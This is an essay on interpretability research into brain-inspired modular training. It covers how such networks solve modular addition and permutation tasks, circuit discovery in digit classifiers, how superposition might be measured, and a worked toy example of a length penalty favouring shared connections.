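He, Wang and colleagues (2026) give "majority voting" an exact meaning in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*. They trained a network with 512 hidden neurons to add modulo 23 and found that each neuron used a single frequency. Each neuron adds to the scores a useful wave, which peaks at the right answer, and two unwanted waves, whose positions depend on the neuron's phase (where its own wave starts). The phases in each frequency group are spread almost evenly around the circle, so the unwanted waves cancel when the neurons' contributions are added.

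For an idealised version of this network, He and colleagues proved that two false peaks remain, at 2a and 2b, each half as high as the true one. When the network adds 5 and 20 modulo 59, for example, the true peak is at 25 and the false ones are at 10 and 40, so the network outputs 25. Many neurons of similar strength contribute to this result, so losing one should matter little. A BIMT network has much less room for redundant neurons, because its training penalises every connection that the network could do without.

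The BIMT results are more like combining remainders than counting votes. If a number below 91 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7, there are 13 possibilities. If it leaves a remainder of 10 when divided by 13, there are seven. Only 10 meets both conditions, and neither remainder can replace the other. This is an example of the Chinese remainder theorem. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that networks trained on modular addition all carry out an approximate version of the theorem.

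The exact version doesn't work for 59 because 59 is prime, so each frequency narrows down the answer less sharply. The neurons for each frequency respond to a group of answers that lie close together on that frequency's circle. Using the same sum of cosines as in the example above, McCracken and colleagues prove that the number of frequencies needed for a comfortable margin grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. They also show that neurons in later layers respond to combinations of these groups. On this view, a BIMT branch narrows down the answer rather than picking one. Guessing among three to seven equally likely candidates would give about the observed accuracies of 15% to 34%.

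### Nine neurons for 24 permutations

There are 24 ways to rearrange four objects, and together they form the permutation group S₄. Doing one rearrangement after another always has the same effect as a single rearrangement from the group. Liu and colleagues trained a network with BIMT to predict that single rearrangement from the other two. It made no mistakes, and its average modularity Q of 0.63 was the highest across their eight tasks. Only nine of the 32 embedding neurons were active.

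Nine looked like the right number because the group can be described with 3 × 3 matrices, which have nine entries. If the corners of a tetrahedron are numbered from 1 to 4, each permutation of the numbers corresponds to a rotation or reflection of the tetrahedron. Each of these movements has its own 3 × 3 matrix, and multiplying two of these matrices gives the matrix for the combined movement. A set of matrices that works this way is called a representation of the group.

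Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, had found that ordinary networks learn such matrices. In their main example, a network learned to combine permutations of five objects. Its embeddings had 17 dimensions, 16 for a 4 × 4 matrix and one for the sign, which is 1 if an even number of swaps produces the permutation and −1 if an odd number does. The researchers recovered the matrices from the network's activations. When they replaced the neurons' activity with the exact matrix entries, the loss fell by 70%, which is strong evidence that the network uses those entries.

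Liu and colleagues tested whether their nine neurons hold the nine entries of the tetrahedron's matrices, possibly mixed together. They searched for the linear transformation that best turned the entries into the learned embedding. The remaining error was 0.56, on a scale where 0 is a perfect fit and 1 means the fit explains nothing. Searches from 100 random starting points gave the same value, so a poor search is unlikely to explain the error.

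Counting dimensions explains part of the failure. One of the nine active neurons, number 22, gives the sign of the permutation. The sign is a representation in its own right, and Chughtai and colleagues point out that different representations occupy perpendicular directions. The nine matrix entries therefore need nine directions, and the sign needs a tenth. The sign can be calculated from the matrix as its determinant, but the determinant is not a linear function of the entries. So although the network has as many active neurons as the matrix has entries, it cannot hold all nine entries in linear form while one neuron is devoted to the sign.

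The other eight neurons are close to 1 or −1 for some permutations and zero for the rest. When Liu and colleagues marked these permutations on a map of the group, they found subgroups and cosets. Combining any two members of a subgroup gives another member, and cosets are shifted copies of subgroups. McCracken and colleagues note that later researchers also found coset-based circuits in ordinary networks trained on permutations, and say that this refutes the claim that all such networks use matrices.

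So a reader can fully label the sign neuron and list the permutations that activate each of the others. This still leaves unexplained how the later layers turn these patterns into the right combination.

The penalty may explain why the textbook matrices are missing. Liu and colleagues estimated how many of the 216 embedding values (nine neurons for 24 permutations) effectively matter. They got about 80 for the learned embedding and between 108 and 153 for three versions of the tetrahedron's matrices. They conjecture that training combined several representations into one with fewer active values. If so, BIMT led the network to a different solution from the textbook one, which needs less wiring but is harder to recognise.

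### A slope that no single neuron holds

For the third task, Liu and colleagues applied BIMT to a two-layer transformer. The network receives an example pair, x₁ and y₁, where y₁ = w × x₁, and then a new number x, for which it must predict w × x. The slope w differs from one sequence to the next, so the network cannot store it in its weights and must infer it from the example. This is called in-context learning.

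BIMT left only a few active neurons in the diagram. The typical prediction error rose from about 0.009 to 0.013 in the published version, and modularity reached only 0.16, compared with 0.09 without a penalty. BIMT can rearrange neurons less freely in a transformer, because the layers read from and write to a shared set of neurons that must stay in the same order throughout the network.

Liu and colleagues looked for the slope in the active neurons after the second layer. Several neurons were correlated with it, but none determined it alone. Two pairs of neurons (8 and 9, 11 and 19) encoded the slope jointly and nonlinearly. This is a distributed code, but it is not evidence of superposition.

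Nonlinear encoding by a pair is also weak evidence that the network has calculated the slope. Suppose one neuron copied x₁ and another copied y₁. If the second neuron's activation is 4, the slope could be 2 (if x₁ is 2) or 4 (if x₁ is 1). The two activations together determine the slope, because it is their ratio, but the network would not yet have done the division. To test whether the network uses a pair as its estimate of the slope, researchers could copy the pair's activations from one sequence into another, as Zhou and colleagues did with intermediate values.

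The diagram also doesn't show where the procedure breaks down. In a second experiment, Liu and colleagues allowed x₁ to come close to zero, where y₁ / x₁ is hard to calculate because tiny changes in x₁ change the result enormously. The transformer predicted well when x₁ was far from zero but badly when it was close. The researchers found this by comparing predictions with true values, which they would have needed to do however clean the wiring looked.

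### When a millionth changes the tree

Liu and colleagues also tested whether repeating the training would produce the same tree for modular addition. They started from the same random weights but added noise with a standard deviation of one millionth. The modules mostly stayed in the same positions, but the connections from the second hidden layer to the output were quite different. They conjecture that training has many branching points, where a tiny difference can change the outcome. Swaps could be one source of these, since a slight change in two wiring penalties can decide whether a pair of neurons is swapped.

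Completely new random weights produced more varied trees. The pattern of three neurons feeding one recurred, and the number of modules was usually odd, which Liu and colleagues take as support for majority voting. That support is weak because an odd number of voters prevents ties between two options, but exact ties are very unlikely when branches add continuous scores for 59 answers. Ordinary networks don't seem to need an odd number either. According to McCracken and colleagues, those that Nanda's team analysed used from three to eight frequencies.

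A reviewer for *Entropy* worried that outcomes would vary even more in larger networks, until no typical structure remained. Liu and colleagues replied that researchers need a theory of which networks are equivalent before they can say whether a small disturbance changes a network superficially or fundamentally.

Research on ordinary networks provides part of such a theory. He and colleagues showed that each neuron starts with a random mixture of all frequencies. The frequency that starts out largest and best aligned between the neuron's incoming and outgoing weights grows fastest and comes to dominate. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) extends this kind of analysis to groups in general, where the initial state determines which representation dominates each neuron. New random weights should therefore change which representations dominate,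 while noise of a millionth should matter only when the leading candidates are almost equal. This fits the observation that the modules mostly stayed in place, although neither analysis includes a length penalty.

Researchers disagree about how fundamental the differences between trained networks are. Chughtai and colleagues trained 50 networks on permutations of five objects and found that the networks varied in which representations they used and how many. They concluded that such networks share a family of algorithms but differ somewhat arbitrarily in the details. McCracken and colleagues regard even the Clock and the Pizza as versions of one abstract algorithm, whereas Zhong and colleagues treat them as different ones. The shared description is enough to explain why both give the right sum, but predicting which sums will fail when a circle is missing requires knowing which of the two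 the network uses.

A BIMT diagram is therefore best read as a description of one trained network. That may be enough for an inspector who examines the same network that people will use. Labels from one training run may not fit the next, even if both networks answer every question correctly. Someone who wants to learn about the task itself would have to compare many diagrams and rely only on what they share.

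## Digit recognition: does tidy wiring help an automated search for circuits?

There is no known formula for distinguishing a handwritten 3 from an 8, so a reader can't check the diagram of a digit-recognition network against a known answer. Liu and colleagues also tried BIMT on MNIST, a standard collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. Nainani later tested whether BIMT makes it easier for a program to find the important parts of such a network.

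### An image classifier in three dimensions

Because images have two dimensions, Liu and colleagues arranged the pixels and each hidden layer's neurons in grids, then stacked the grids. The length of a connection now includes the distance across the grid in both directions as well as the step to the next layer. The program could swap neurons but not pixels, since moving pixels would scramble the image. The penalty strength λ rose in four stages from 0.001 to 0.3 and, unlike in the formula tasks, did not fall again at the end.

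In the original paper, the network classified 98.0% of the test images correctly with BIMT and 98.5% without it. In the published version, Liu and colleagues averaged five runs and got 98.2% with BIMT, 98.4% with L1 alone and 98.5% without a penalty. These gaps are about as large as the variation between runs. Modularity Q was 0.07 without a penalty, 0.10 with L1 and 0.24 with BIMT. L1 therefore accounts for only about a sixth of the gain in modularity, whereas sparsity accounted for most of the gain on the formulas. BIMT's 0.24 is still below the 0.3 to 0.4 usually found in networks with well-defined groups.

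Some of what Liu and colleagues saw in the diagram has a simple explanation. The area of the image that the network reads shrank during training because BIMT removed connections from pixels near the edge that are always zero. A weight from such a pixel never affects the output, so any penalty on weights would remove it. The outputs for 1 and 7 also became neighbours, which the authors suggest is probably because the digits look alike. This is plausible, since putting two outputs side by side saves wiring if they draw on the same neurons. But it could also be chance, since any given pair would be neighbours one time in five if ten outputs were in a row in random order.

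The colours of the lines showed that most weights in the middle layer were negative and most in the last layer were positive. From this, Liu and colleagues concluded that the middle layer uses "pattern mismatching", in which the absence of certain patterns makes a digit more likely. For example, suppose a ReLU neuron that adds to the score for the digit 8 has a bias of 1 and a weight of −1 from another neuron that detects some pattern. Its activation is 1 when the pattern is absent and falls to 0 when the pattern appears with strength 1. The neuron could not be active without its positive bias, which the diagram leaves out.

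The paper's appendix gives the signs the other way round, with mostly positive weights in the middle layer and mostly negative ones in the last. The interpretation could still hold, because a path with one negative and one positive weight makes the pattern count against the digit in either order. But Liu and colleagues didn't test the interpretation by removing neurons, and they don't know why the signs separate.

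The paper also shows the incoming weights of the first-layer neurons as small images. Thirty-eight neurons had large total weights, and their images looked more complex than simple edge detectors. The paper does not explain what any of these neurons represents or how the later layers combine them, although it does for the formulas.

### Finding a circuit by copying activations

In *Evaluating Brain-Inspired Modular Training in Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani (2024) used a program to look for circuits in digit-recognition networks. The program relies on activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a network into another to find which neurons affect the output.

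Nainani looked for a circuit that detects circles by pairing images of an 8 (the "clean" input) with images of a 3 (the "corrupted" input). The program runs the network on the 8 and saves every activation, along with the ten output scores, called logits. It then runs the network on the 3, but replaces one neuron's activation with the value saved from the 8 and lets the later layers compute as usual. If the logits move towards those for the 8, the neuron carries some of the information that distinguishes the two images.

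Suppose the network has only two logits, one for "3" and one for "8". They are (1, 5) for the clean image and (6, 2) for the corrupted one, which are about 5.8 apart. Copying neuron A's activation changes the corrupted logits to (3, 4), which is 2.2 from the clean ones. Copying neuron B's changes them to (6, 2.5), which is 5.6 away, so neuron A ranks higher.

The program repeats this for every neuron, averages the distances over many image pairs and keeps the K neurons with the smallest distances in each layer. These neurons and the connections between them form the circuit. Nainani doesn't report the value of K or what happens to the activity of neurons outside the circuit during testing.

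Nainani also paired 6 with 5 to look for a circuit that detects circles, and used pairs such as 4 (clean) and 9 (corrupted) to look for one that detects straight lines. Nainani compared the same five training methods that Liu and colleagues had tested on a formula. In the table, the logit gap is the distance between the logits of the full network and those of its circuit, so a lower number means a more faithful circuit. A sparsity of 0.986 means the circuit contains about 1.4% of the possible connections.

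| Training | Circles: logit gap | Circles: sparsity | Circles: search time (s) | Lines: logit gap | Lines: sparsity | Lines: search time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIMT | 1.27 | 0.986 | 93.8 | 1.33 | 0.984 | 84.5 |
| L1 and length penalty | 1.80 | 0.982 | 94.3 | 1.47 | 0.981 | 86.5 |
| L1 and swaps | 1.95 | 0.963 | 94.8 | 1.69 | 0.958 | 86.9 |
| L1 alone | 2.34 | 0.955 | 94.3 | 1.38 | 0.956 | 86.1 |
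| No penalty | 8.94 | 0.864 | 95.4 | 7.12 | 0.864 | 86.5 |

Nainani concluded that these results refute the idea that modularity only helps people visualize small networks. BIMT comes first in every column, and all four penalized networks have much smaller gaps than the dense one, but BIMT's advantage over L1 alone is less consistent. For circles, the 95% confidence intervals are well apart, but for lines they overlap almost completely (1.33 ± 0.30 and 1.38 ± 0.27).

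The logit gap also depends on the scale of the logits: doubling every logit in a network and its circuit would double the gap without changing any answer. Penalties that shrink weights can shrink logits too, so part of the difference between the dense network and the others may come from smaller logits. Accuracy isn't affected by this kind of scaling. On images of 3 and 8, the BIMT circuit was right 97.04% of the time and the L1 circuit 96.08%, a much smaller difference than their logit gaps of 1.27 and 2.34 might lead one to expect.

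### A smaller circuit from a sparser network

BIMT's circle circuit has about a third as many connections as the circuit from L1 alone, and a tenth as many as the dense network's. But the search selects neurons rather than connections. If it keeps the same number of neurons per layer (K) in every network, a sparser network will yield a sparser circuit because fewer connections run between the chosen neurons. The dense network's circuits have the same sparsity, 0.8635, for circles and for lines, as we would expect if K alone determined the number of connections. Nainani also notes that sparse networks give sparser circuits. The sparsity columns therefore mostly reflect the training penalty rather than how compactly each network detects circles.

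The search was only 0.6% to 2.7% faster on networks trained with BIMT than on those trained with the other methods. Nainani attributes this to a smaller search space, but a program that tests every neuron needs the same number of runs regardless of how many weights are close to zero. Nainani also timed the trained networks on 500,000 images, and BIMT was 1.7% slower than L1 alone, although networks of the same size do the same arithmetic. Differences of one or two percent may therefore have nothing to do with modularity. Swapping neurons during BIMT training increased memory use by almost half and made training much slower.

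More importantly, researchers can test small circuits thoroughly. Senthil Kumar (2026), in *Circuit Condensation*, points out that a circuit with 13 connections has 78 pairs and 8,192 subsets, few enough to test them all, while a circuit with 400 connections has 2⁴⁰⁰ subsets, too many to test. Senthil Kumar trained language models to concentrate a behaviour in fewer connections and tested every subset of 19 small circuits. In eleven of them every connection was necessary, and the other eight still contained removable connections.

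Removing pairs of connections also revealed dependencies that single removals had missed. Nainani's search could miss such dependencies too, because it copies one activation at a time. Suppose a neuron becomes active only when three inputs are all present, like the example with a bias of −2 in the section on algebra. If all three are missing in the corrupted run, restoring any one changes nothing, so the search ranks all three as unimportant. This could easily happen in a BIMT network, since BIMT's branches for modular addition depended heavily on one another.

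The confidence intervals also don't show how much the results would vary if the networks were trained again. Nainani appears to have trained one network with each method, then measured each circuit 50 times on samples of 500 images, so the intervals only reflect variation between image samples. In the addition task, changing the starting weights by about a millionth was enough to rearrange the final connections. According to *Position* (2026), most circuit studies analyse a single model, so researchers usually don't know whether the same circuit would appear with another random seed.

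### A circle or a stroke?

Nainani chose the digit pairs because an 8 and a 6 contain closed loops, while a 3 and a 5 do not. But in both pairs, the digit with the loop also has a stroke at the lower left that the other digit lacks. A neuron that responds to ink there would pass the test without detecting circles. A neuron in a later layer that only adds to the score for 8 would also pass.

Other digits could separate these explanations. A circle detector should respond to a 9, which has a loop but usually no ink at the lower left. A stroke detector should respond to a 2, which has ink there but usually no loop. In the straight-line test, the "line" circuit could similarly be responding to the absence of a circle, because a 4 with an open top differs from a 9 mainly in having no loop, and many people write both with a straight stem.

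Nainani aimed to improve the search, not to explain the networks, and the paper lists testing what a circuit does as a separate step after finding it. Without that step, the result meets none of the three tests of legibility. Nobody has established what the selected neurons represent, predicted which images the network would misread without them, or stated how they recognize a digit. A circuit that reproduces 97% of the answers for two digits is a good place to start looking for those explanations.

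### A warning about mixed neurons

Nainani warned that training for modularity might make a network so sparse that all its neurons become polysemantic, each responding to a mixture of unrelated inputs. The circuits found in such a network would not be interpretable modules, even if they had few connections.

BIMT might make features more likely to share neurons. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) summarizes work by Lecomte and colleagues, who found that features can end up sharing a neuron by accident even when there are enough neurons for all of them. It lists penalties on weights or activity among the possible causes, along with random starting weights and noise. If two features happen to align most with the same neuron early in training, further training can reinforce the overlap. But BIMT doesn't always have this effect. In the shared-features task, each of three neurons corresponded neatly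 to a different square.

Polysemantic neurons would not prove superposition either, as the example of a + b and a − b showed. According to *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, neurons can also be polysemantic because the network encodes features nonlinearly or builds its representations without separate features. Researchers would therefore have to count the features in a layer as well as those each neuron responds to.

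As of December 2026, no published study appears to have made either measurement in a BIMT network. Related methods have been studied more. *Modular Training of Neural Networks* (2025) reports that splitting an image model into separate components made its circuits smaller, but this result also concerns the circuits' size rather than their meaning.

The closest evidence on meaning comes from Ranka, Pandere and D'souza (2026), in *Topographic Training Concentrates Causal Circuits Without Improving Neuron Monosemanticity*. They trained vision transformers to recognize 100 kinds of object, with a penalty that makes neighbouring neurons on a grid have similar weights. The penalty encourages a spatial layout but does not penalize long connections.

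For each of 20 classes, Ranka and colleagues found the 16 neurons that responded most strongly, then copied their activations into images of other classes. Without the penalty, this changed the logits 1.68 times as much as copying 16 random neurons did. With the strongest penalty, the ratio was 2.79. Yet individual neurons became no more selective. On a scale from 0 (responding equally to all classes) to 1 (responding to only one), they averaged 0.234 without the penalty and 0.236 with it. A group of neurons can therefore gain influence over the output without its members becoming easier to label, which is close to what Nainani feared. However, the neurons in each group were only 6% closer together than without the penalty, and a score based on object classes could miss neurons that respond to a texture or a part found in many classes.

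Ranka and colleagues also looked for superposition with sparse autoencoders, the separate networks that pull features apart. The number of active features fell by 11%, but accuracy also fell, from 61.2% to 59.6%, which could explain much of the drop in active features. More than a thousand features were still active at a time, so the autoencoders had hardly separated them. This result provides little evidence about superposition, even in these transformers.

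### The measurement that would settle it

Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, provide a method that researchers could apply to BIMT. They record a layer's activations over many inputs and train a sparse autoencoder to rebuild them from a larger set of features, only a few of which should be active at once. They then calculate each feature's share p of the total feature activity and combine the shares into a number of effective features:

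F = e^H, where H = −Σ p × ln p

If four features have equal shares of the activity, F is 4. If one has 70% and the other three have 10% each, F is about 2.6, because the weaker features take up less of the layer's capacity. The measure of superposition is F divided by the number of neurons. A value above 1 means the layer represents more effective features than it has neurons.

Bereska and colleagues tested the method on small networks that compressed 20 features into five neurons. Its results correlated at 0.94 with values calculated directly from the networks' weights. They also used it on MNIST networks of the same general type as Liu's, but to study resistance to deliberately misleading images. The absolute number of features depends on the autoencoder's settings, so it is safest to compare networks under identical settings.

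BIMT would require dividing the number of effective features by the number of active neurons only. It leaves many neurons nearly unused, so counting all of them could hide superposition in the rest. Suppose a layer has 100 neurons, of which 38 are active, and the autoencoder finds 57 effective features. Dividing by 100 gives 0.57 features per neuron, which suggests that the layer has enough neurons to represent each feature separately. Dividing by 38 gives 1.5, which means that some features must share active neurons.

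A fair experiment would train many networks with each of the five methods, match them for accuracy, and compare their effective features per active neuron. If BIMT scored higher than L1 alone, the length penalty or the swaps would be packing more features into the remaining neurons. A lower score would not refute Nainani's warning, because superposition can fall while polysemanticity rises. Dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, can make neurons more polysemantic by spreading each feature over several of them, but Bereska and colleagues found that it reduced the number of effective features by up to half.

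The experiment would therefore also need to test individual neurons. Researchers could label each active neuron using one set of images, predict which digits the network would confuse if that neuron were removed, and check the prediction on new images. None of this would take much computing power. The public code for the method, KindXiaoming's *Brain-inspired Modular Training (BIMT)*, includes the MNIST experiment and runs on a single ordinary processor in a few hours at most.

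## A small network solved by hand: when a length penalty rewards sharing a connection

Nobody has yet measured superposition in a BIMT network, but we can calculate whether a length penalty could ever reward it. This section uses an invented, untrained network with round numbers to keep the arithmetic short. The example can show that such a penalty sometimes favours superposition, but not how often this happens in trained networks.

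Two features, x₁ and x₂, start in one group of neurons and must reach a distant group. Each feature is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, independently of the other. The route has three connections: a short one of length 1 to a carrier neuron, a long one of length 8 to a second carrier near the target, and another short one to the output. The carriers are linear, so they pass on whatever sum they receive, positive or negative. The outputs are ReLUs, and there are no biases.

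In the dedicated design, each feature has its own path, and the network makes no errors. In the shared design, the network sends the difference h = x₁ − x₂ over a single long connection and recovers the features as ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h). If only x₁ is on, h is 1 and the outputs are 1 and 0. If only x₂ is on, h is −1 and the outputs are 0 and 1. If both are off, h is 0 and both outputs are correctly 0. If both are on, h is also 0, so both outputs are 0 instead of 1 and the squared error is 2. Both features are on with probability p², so the expected squared error is 2p².

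The shared design is a case of superposition because one dimension represents two features. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the same code as a worked example, but without a penalty on the connections.

### The cheapest weights

A feature arrives at full strength if the three weights on its path multiply to 1. Many combinations do this, such as 1, 1 and 1, or 4, 0.25 and 1, and the penalty favours the cheapest. For a path with weights a, b and c, the problem is to minimize

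a + 8b + c, where a × b × c = 1

Raising one weight by 1% and lowering another by 1% leaves the product almost unchanged. If the three terms of the sum differ, such a change can lower the total by shrinking a larger term and raising a smaller one. The total is therefore lowest when all three terms are equal. If each term is t, the weights are t, t/8 and t. Their product, t³/8, must be 1, so t is 2. The weights are then 2, 0.25 and 2, and the path's penalty is 6. Two such paths have a total penalty of 12.

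In the shared design, each feature still has its own short connection at each end, but the two features share one long connection. With the same weight sizes, the four short connections add 8 to the penalty and the long one adds 2, for a total of 10. The long connection doesn't need a larger weight to carry the second feature. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) gives a similar example, in which two features with opposite signs both need doubling and a single weight of 2 doubles both.

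Rebalancing the weights lowers the penalty a little further. The sum is now 2a + 8b + 2c, which is again smallest when the three terms are equal. If each term is t, the product of the weights is t/2 × t/8 × t/2, or t³/32. Setting this to 1 gives t = 32^(1/3), about 3.17. The weights on the short connections are then about 1.59 (negative for x₂), the weight on the long connection is about 0.40, and the total penalty is 3 × 32^(1/3) ≈ 9.52.

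### Three regimes

The network can also drop both features and always output zero. It then needs no connections, but its expected squared error is 2p. The table shows each design's total loss (expected squared error plus penalty) when λ is 0.001.

| p | Drop both features | Dedicated | Shared | Lowest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.003 | 0.006 | 0.012 | 0.0095 | Drop both |
| 0.01 | 0.020 | 0.012 | 0.0097 | Shared |
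| 0.05 | 0.100 | 0.012 | 0.0145 | Dedicated |

Sharing a connection gives the lowest loss when p is between about 0.0048 and 0.035. At p = 0.003, the features are so rare that ignoring them adds less to the loss than any wiring that could carry them. At p = 0.01, carrying them lowers the loss. Both are on in only one of every 10,000 inputs, so sharing adds an error of 0.0002 and reduces the wiring penalty by about 0.0025. At p = 0.05, both are on in one of every 400 inputs, and sharing adds an error of 0.005, twice the reduction in the penalty. Carrying only one of the features never gives the lowest loss.

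The table assumes that the weights on each path multiply to exactly 1. In training, the penalty would pull the product slightly below 1, but allowing for this does not change which design is best in any row. The charges are realistic. In the layout Liu and colleagues used for formulas, the shortest connection has length 0.1, and connections of length 0.1 and 0.8 have the same charges as those in the table during the middle phase of training, when λ is 0.01.

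Elhage and colleagues found the same three outcomes when they trained networks with two features and one hidden dimension. Depending on how rare and how important the features were, the network ignored the second feature, stored both with opposite signs, or gave the second the whole dimension. The transitions were sharp because the best solution changes where two loss curves cross, as it does here. But their networks had only one dimension, and using it carried no penalty. The network in the illustration has room for two paths and uses only one because of the length penalty.

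An ordinary L1 penalty, which ignores length, would also favour sharing. If the middle connection had length 1 like the others, the dedicated design would cost 6 and the shared one about 4.76. Both costs grow with the cube root of the middle connection's length, so at length 8 they double, and so does the saving. The larger saving raises the upper limit for sharing from about p = 0.025 to 0.035. Penalising length therefore strengthens the existing incentive to share, most of all for the longest connections.

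### A cleaner diagram with more errors

The dedicated network has six lines, two of them long. The shared network has five lines, only one of them long, so it looks cleaner even though it makes mistakes and the dedicated network doesn't.

How often the network makes these errors depends on the data. Whether or not the features are independent, the expected error is twice the probability that both are on. With λ at 0.001, sharing beats separate paths when both features are on in fewer than about one in 800 inputs. Suppose x₁ indicates smoke, x₂ indicates heat, and the training data rarely contain both. The network would correctly detect smoke alone or heat alone, but when a fire produced both, it would detect neither. The diagram doesn't show how rarely smoke and heat occurred together in training, or whether the combination will stay rare in use.

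Data can determine the best wiring in other ways. In *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations*, Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2024) studied linear networks that reproduce several variables with as little activity as possible, without letting any activity fall below zero. A neuron that mixes two variables therefore needs a bias large enough to offset the lowest value their sum can take. If both variables can fall to −1 at the same time, that bias is 2. For uncorrelated variables, the comparison depends on squared biases, which are 4 for the mixed neuron and 1 + 1 for two separate ones, so separate neurons are better. If the variables' sum never falls below −1.2, the mixed neuron's squared bias is only 1.44, and mixing is better. In one experiment, removing a single data point changed the best solution from separate neurons to mixed ones. These networks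 had more neurons than variables, so the mixing was not superposition.

A researcher who used only linear probes might also conclude that the long, shared connection carries both features poorly, when it carries them almost perfectly except when they coincide. Shi and colleagues calculate that the best linear readout of h explains only half of the variation in either feature, however rare the features are. A ReLU explains about 99% of it at p = 0.01.

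### Why long lines get thin

In the dedicated design, the short connections each have a weight of 2 and the long one has a weight of 0.25, but removing any of the three loses the feature completely. The weights differ only because the length penalty gives longer connections smaller weights, through the rescaling described in the first section. Here, the long connection is eight times as long as each short one, so it has an eighth of the weight.

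BIMT diagrams partly hide this effect because they scale line thickness within each layer. The two long lines would have full thickness if they were alone in their layer. Suppose the layer also contains one connection from a local path of three length-1 connections, for which the penalty is smallest when all three weights are 1. The long lines would then be a quarter as thick as the local one, although both paths deliver a feature at full strength.

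The product of the weights along a path is a better guide, because rescaling cannot change it. *Path-SGD* (2015) measures a network's size using these products. *A Rescaling-Invariant Lipschitz Bound Based on Path-Metrics for Modern ReLU Network Parameterizations* (2024) also counts paths that start at a hidden or output neuron and includes that neuron's bias in the product.

The two designs differ in their path products. The dedicated network has two paths, each with a product of 1. The shared network has four, because each feature reaches its own output with a product of 1 and the other output with a product of −1. However, the number of paths grows quickly with network size. A network with three fully connected hidden layers of 32 neurons has 32,768 paths from each input to each output.

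### From two features to many

With only two features, a careful reader could see that they share a connection without calculating any products. One positive and one negative line enter the first carrier, and one of each leaves the second, so both features must use the long line, where they can cancel out. A patient reader could do the same for fifty such pairs.

The penalty also discourages some more complicated kinds of sharing. Three features could share two long connections by using the three directions from the example in the first section, which are 120 degrees apart. The penalty would then be about 18.2, slightly more than for three separate paths (18) and much more than for one shared pair plus one separate path (15.5).

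A layer with too few neurons can still force many features to share them. In one of the toy models that Olah and colleagues trained, 100 features pass through 20 dimensions. Multiplying the incoming and outgoing weights gives an effective connection from every feature to every output, or 10,000 in total. The task needs only the 100 that connect each feature to its own output. The other 9,900 are interference weights, which are side effects of sharing dimensions. With a more complicated task, useful and interference weights overlapped in size, so a reader could not separate them by ignoring the small ones.

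*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* reports the same problem in a trained one-layer transformer. Its 2.9 million parameters expand into about 331 million effective weights, and both helpful and harmful ones occur at every size. The largest weight from the text fragment "IN" directly to the output makes "utions" more likely as the next fragment, although that sequence never occurs in the training data. To find out which weights helped, the researchers had to measure how removing them changed the model's errors on real text. Neither this model nor the toy models had a length penalty, but adding one would not make it possible to tell a weight's purpose from its size.

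### When length works against sharing

The calculation assumes that both features travel the same route. If their sources or targets are far apart, the connections to a shared carrier must be longer, and a length penalty can then prevent superposition instead of encouraging it. Suppose each of the four short connections in the shared design has length s instead of 1. The total penalty is then about 9.52 × s^(2/3), which reaches 12, the penalty for separate paths, when s is √2, or about 1.41. If s is any larger, separate paths have the lower penalty even if the features never coincide. An ordinary L1 penalty, which does not depend on length, would still favour sharing.

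BIMT could also avoid a long connection by swapping neurons, including outputs, until they are close to the neurons that feed them. So the example applies mainly where neurons cannot move, or where moving them would lengthen other connections.

The result also depends on the carriers being linear. A ReLU carrier would turn h = −1 into zero and lose x₂. A bias could keep the signal from becoming negative, but the outputs would then need biases to undo the shift. If the penalty also covers biases, as BIMT's does, and treats them as connections of length 1, the total penalty for this shared design is about 12.9, higher than for the dedicated one. Sharing would give the lower penalty only if the long connection were longer than about 48. Transformers have a linear route, the residual stream, that carries information between layers.

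Even where sharing has the lowest total loss, training may not find it, because gradient descent changes weights in small steps and could settle on two separate paths.

### Sharing by accident

The accidental sharing mentioned in the section on digit recognition happens even when it saves nothing. Lecomte and colleagues, in *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, call it incidental polysemanticity. A longer account, *Incidental polysemanticity*, explains it with a network that reproduces its input, in which only one feature is on at a time, through a hidden layer with more neurons than features. An L1 penalty on the network's activity pulls all of a feature's weights towards zero at the same rate, while learning strengthens each weight in proportion to its size. Large weights grow and small ones disappear, so each feature ends up depending on a single neuron, usually the one it was most strongly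 connected to at the start.

Sometimes two features start with their strongest connection to the same neuron. With 100 features and 1,000 neurons, there are 4,950 pairs of features, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of such a collision, so we would expect about five. In roughly half of them, the two weights have the same sign, and interference pushes at least one feature off the neuron. In the other half, the signs are opposite, and the output ReLUs separate the features exactly as in the shared design. Two or three neurons would therefore end up polysemantic, although about 900 are free. The network would need roughly as many neurons as the square of the number of features to make collisions unlikely.

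In this model, no two features are ever on together, so sharing a connection causes no errors that training would correct. A commenter predicted that polysemanticity would fall sharply if features sometimes occurred together, and the researchers agreed this was worth testing.

The cause of the sharing affects whether it can be repaired. Lecomte and colleagues suggest copying a polysemantic neuron, halving the outgoing weights, adding a little noise to the incoming ones and training for a few more steps, hoping each copy will take over one feature. In the constructed network at p = 0.01, separate paths would have a higher total loss than the shared one, so the penalty would work against this repair. Lecomte and colleagues leave open whether researchers can tell accidental sharing from necessary sharing by examining only the finished network.

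### A penalty on use instead of length

A different penalty can favour separate paths. Qian, Liang and Fiete (2025), in *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation*, started from the observation that the noise in real neurons grows with their activity. A connection multiplies this noise by its weight, so the resulting error depends on both. They turned this idea into a penalty that needs no actual noise:

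penalty = Σ ( weight² × activity² )

The sum runs over every connection, and the activity is that of the neuron sending the signal.

This penalty reverses the result of the illustration. Suppose only x₁ is on. On the last connection to its output, weight times activity must equal 1, so the penalty there is 1 in both designs. In the shared design, the same signal also travels along the connection to the wrong output, where the ReLU removes it, and this adds another 1. Rescaling can make the penalty on earlier connections arbitrarily small, but it cannot reduce the penalty on these last ones. For rare features, the total penalty is therefore about twice as large with sharing as with separate paths. A length penalty doesn't depend on how often a signal uses a connection, which is why it favors sharing when features are rare.

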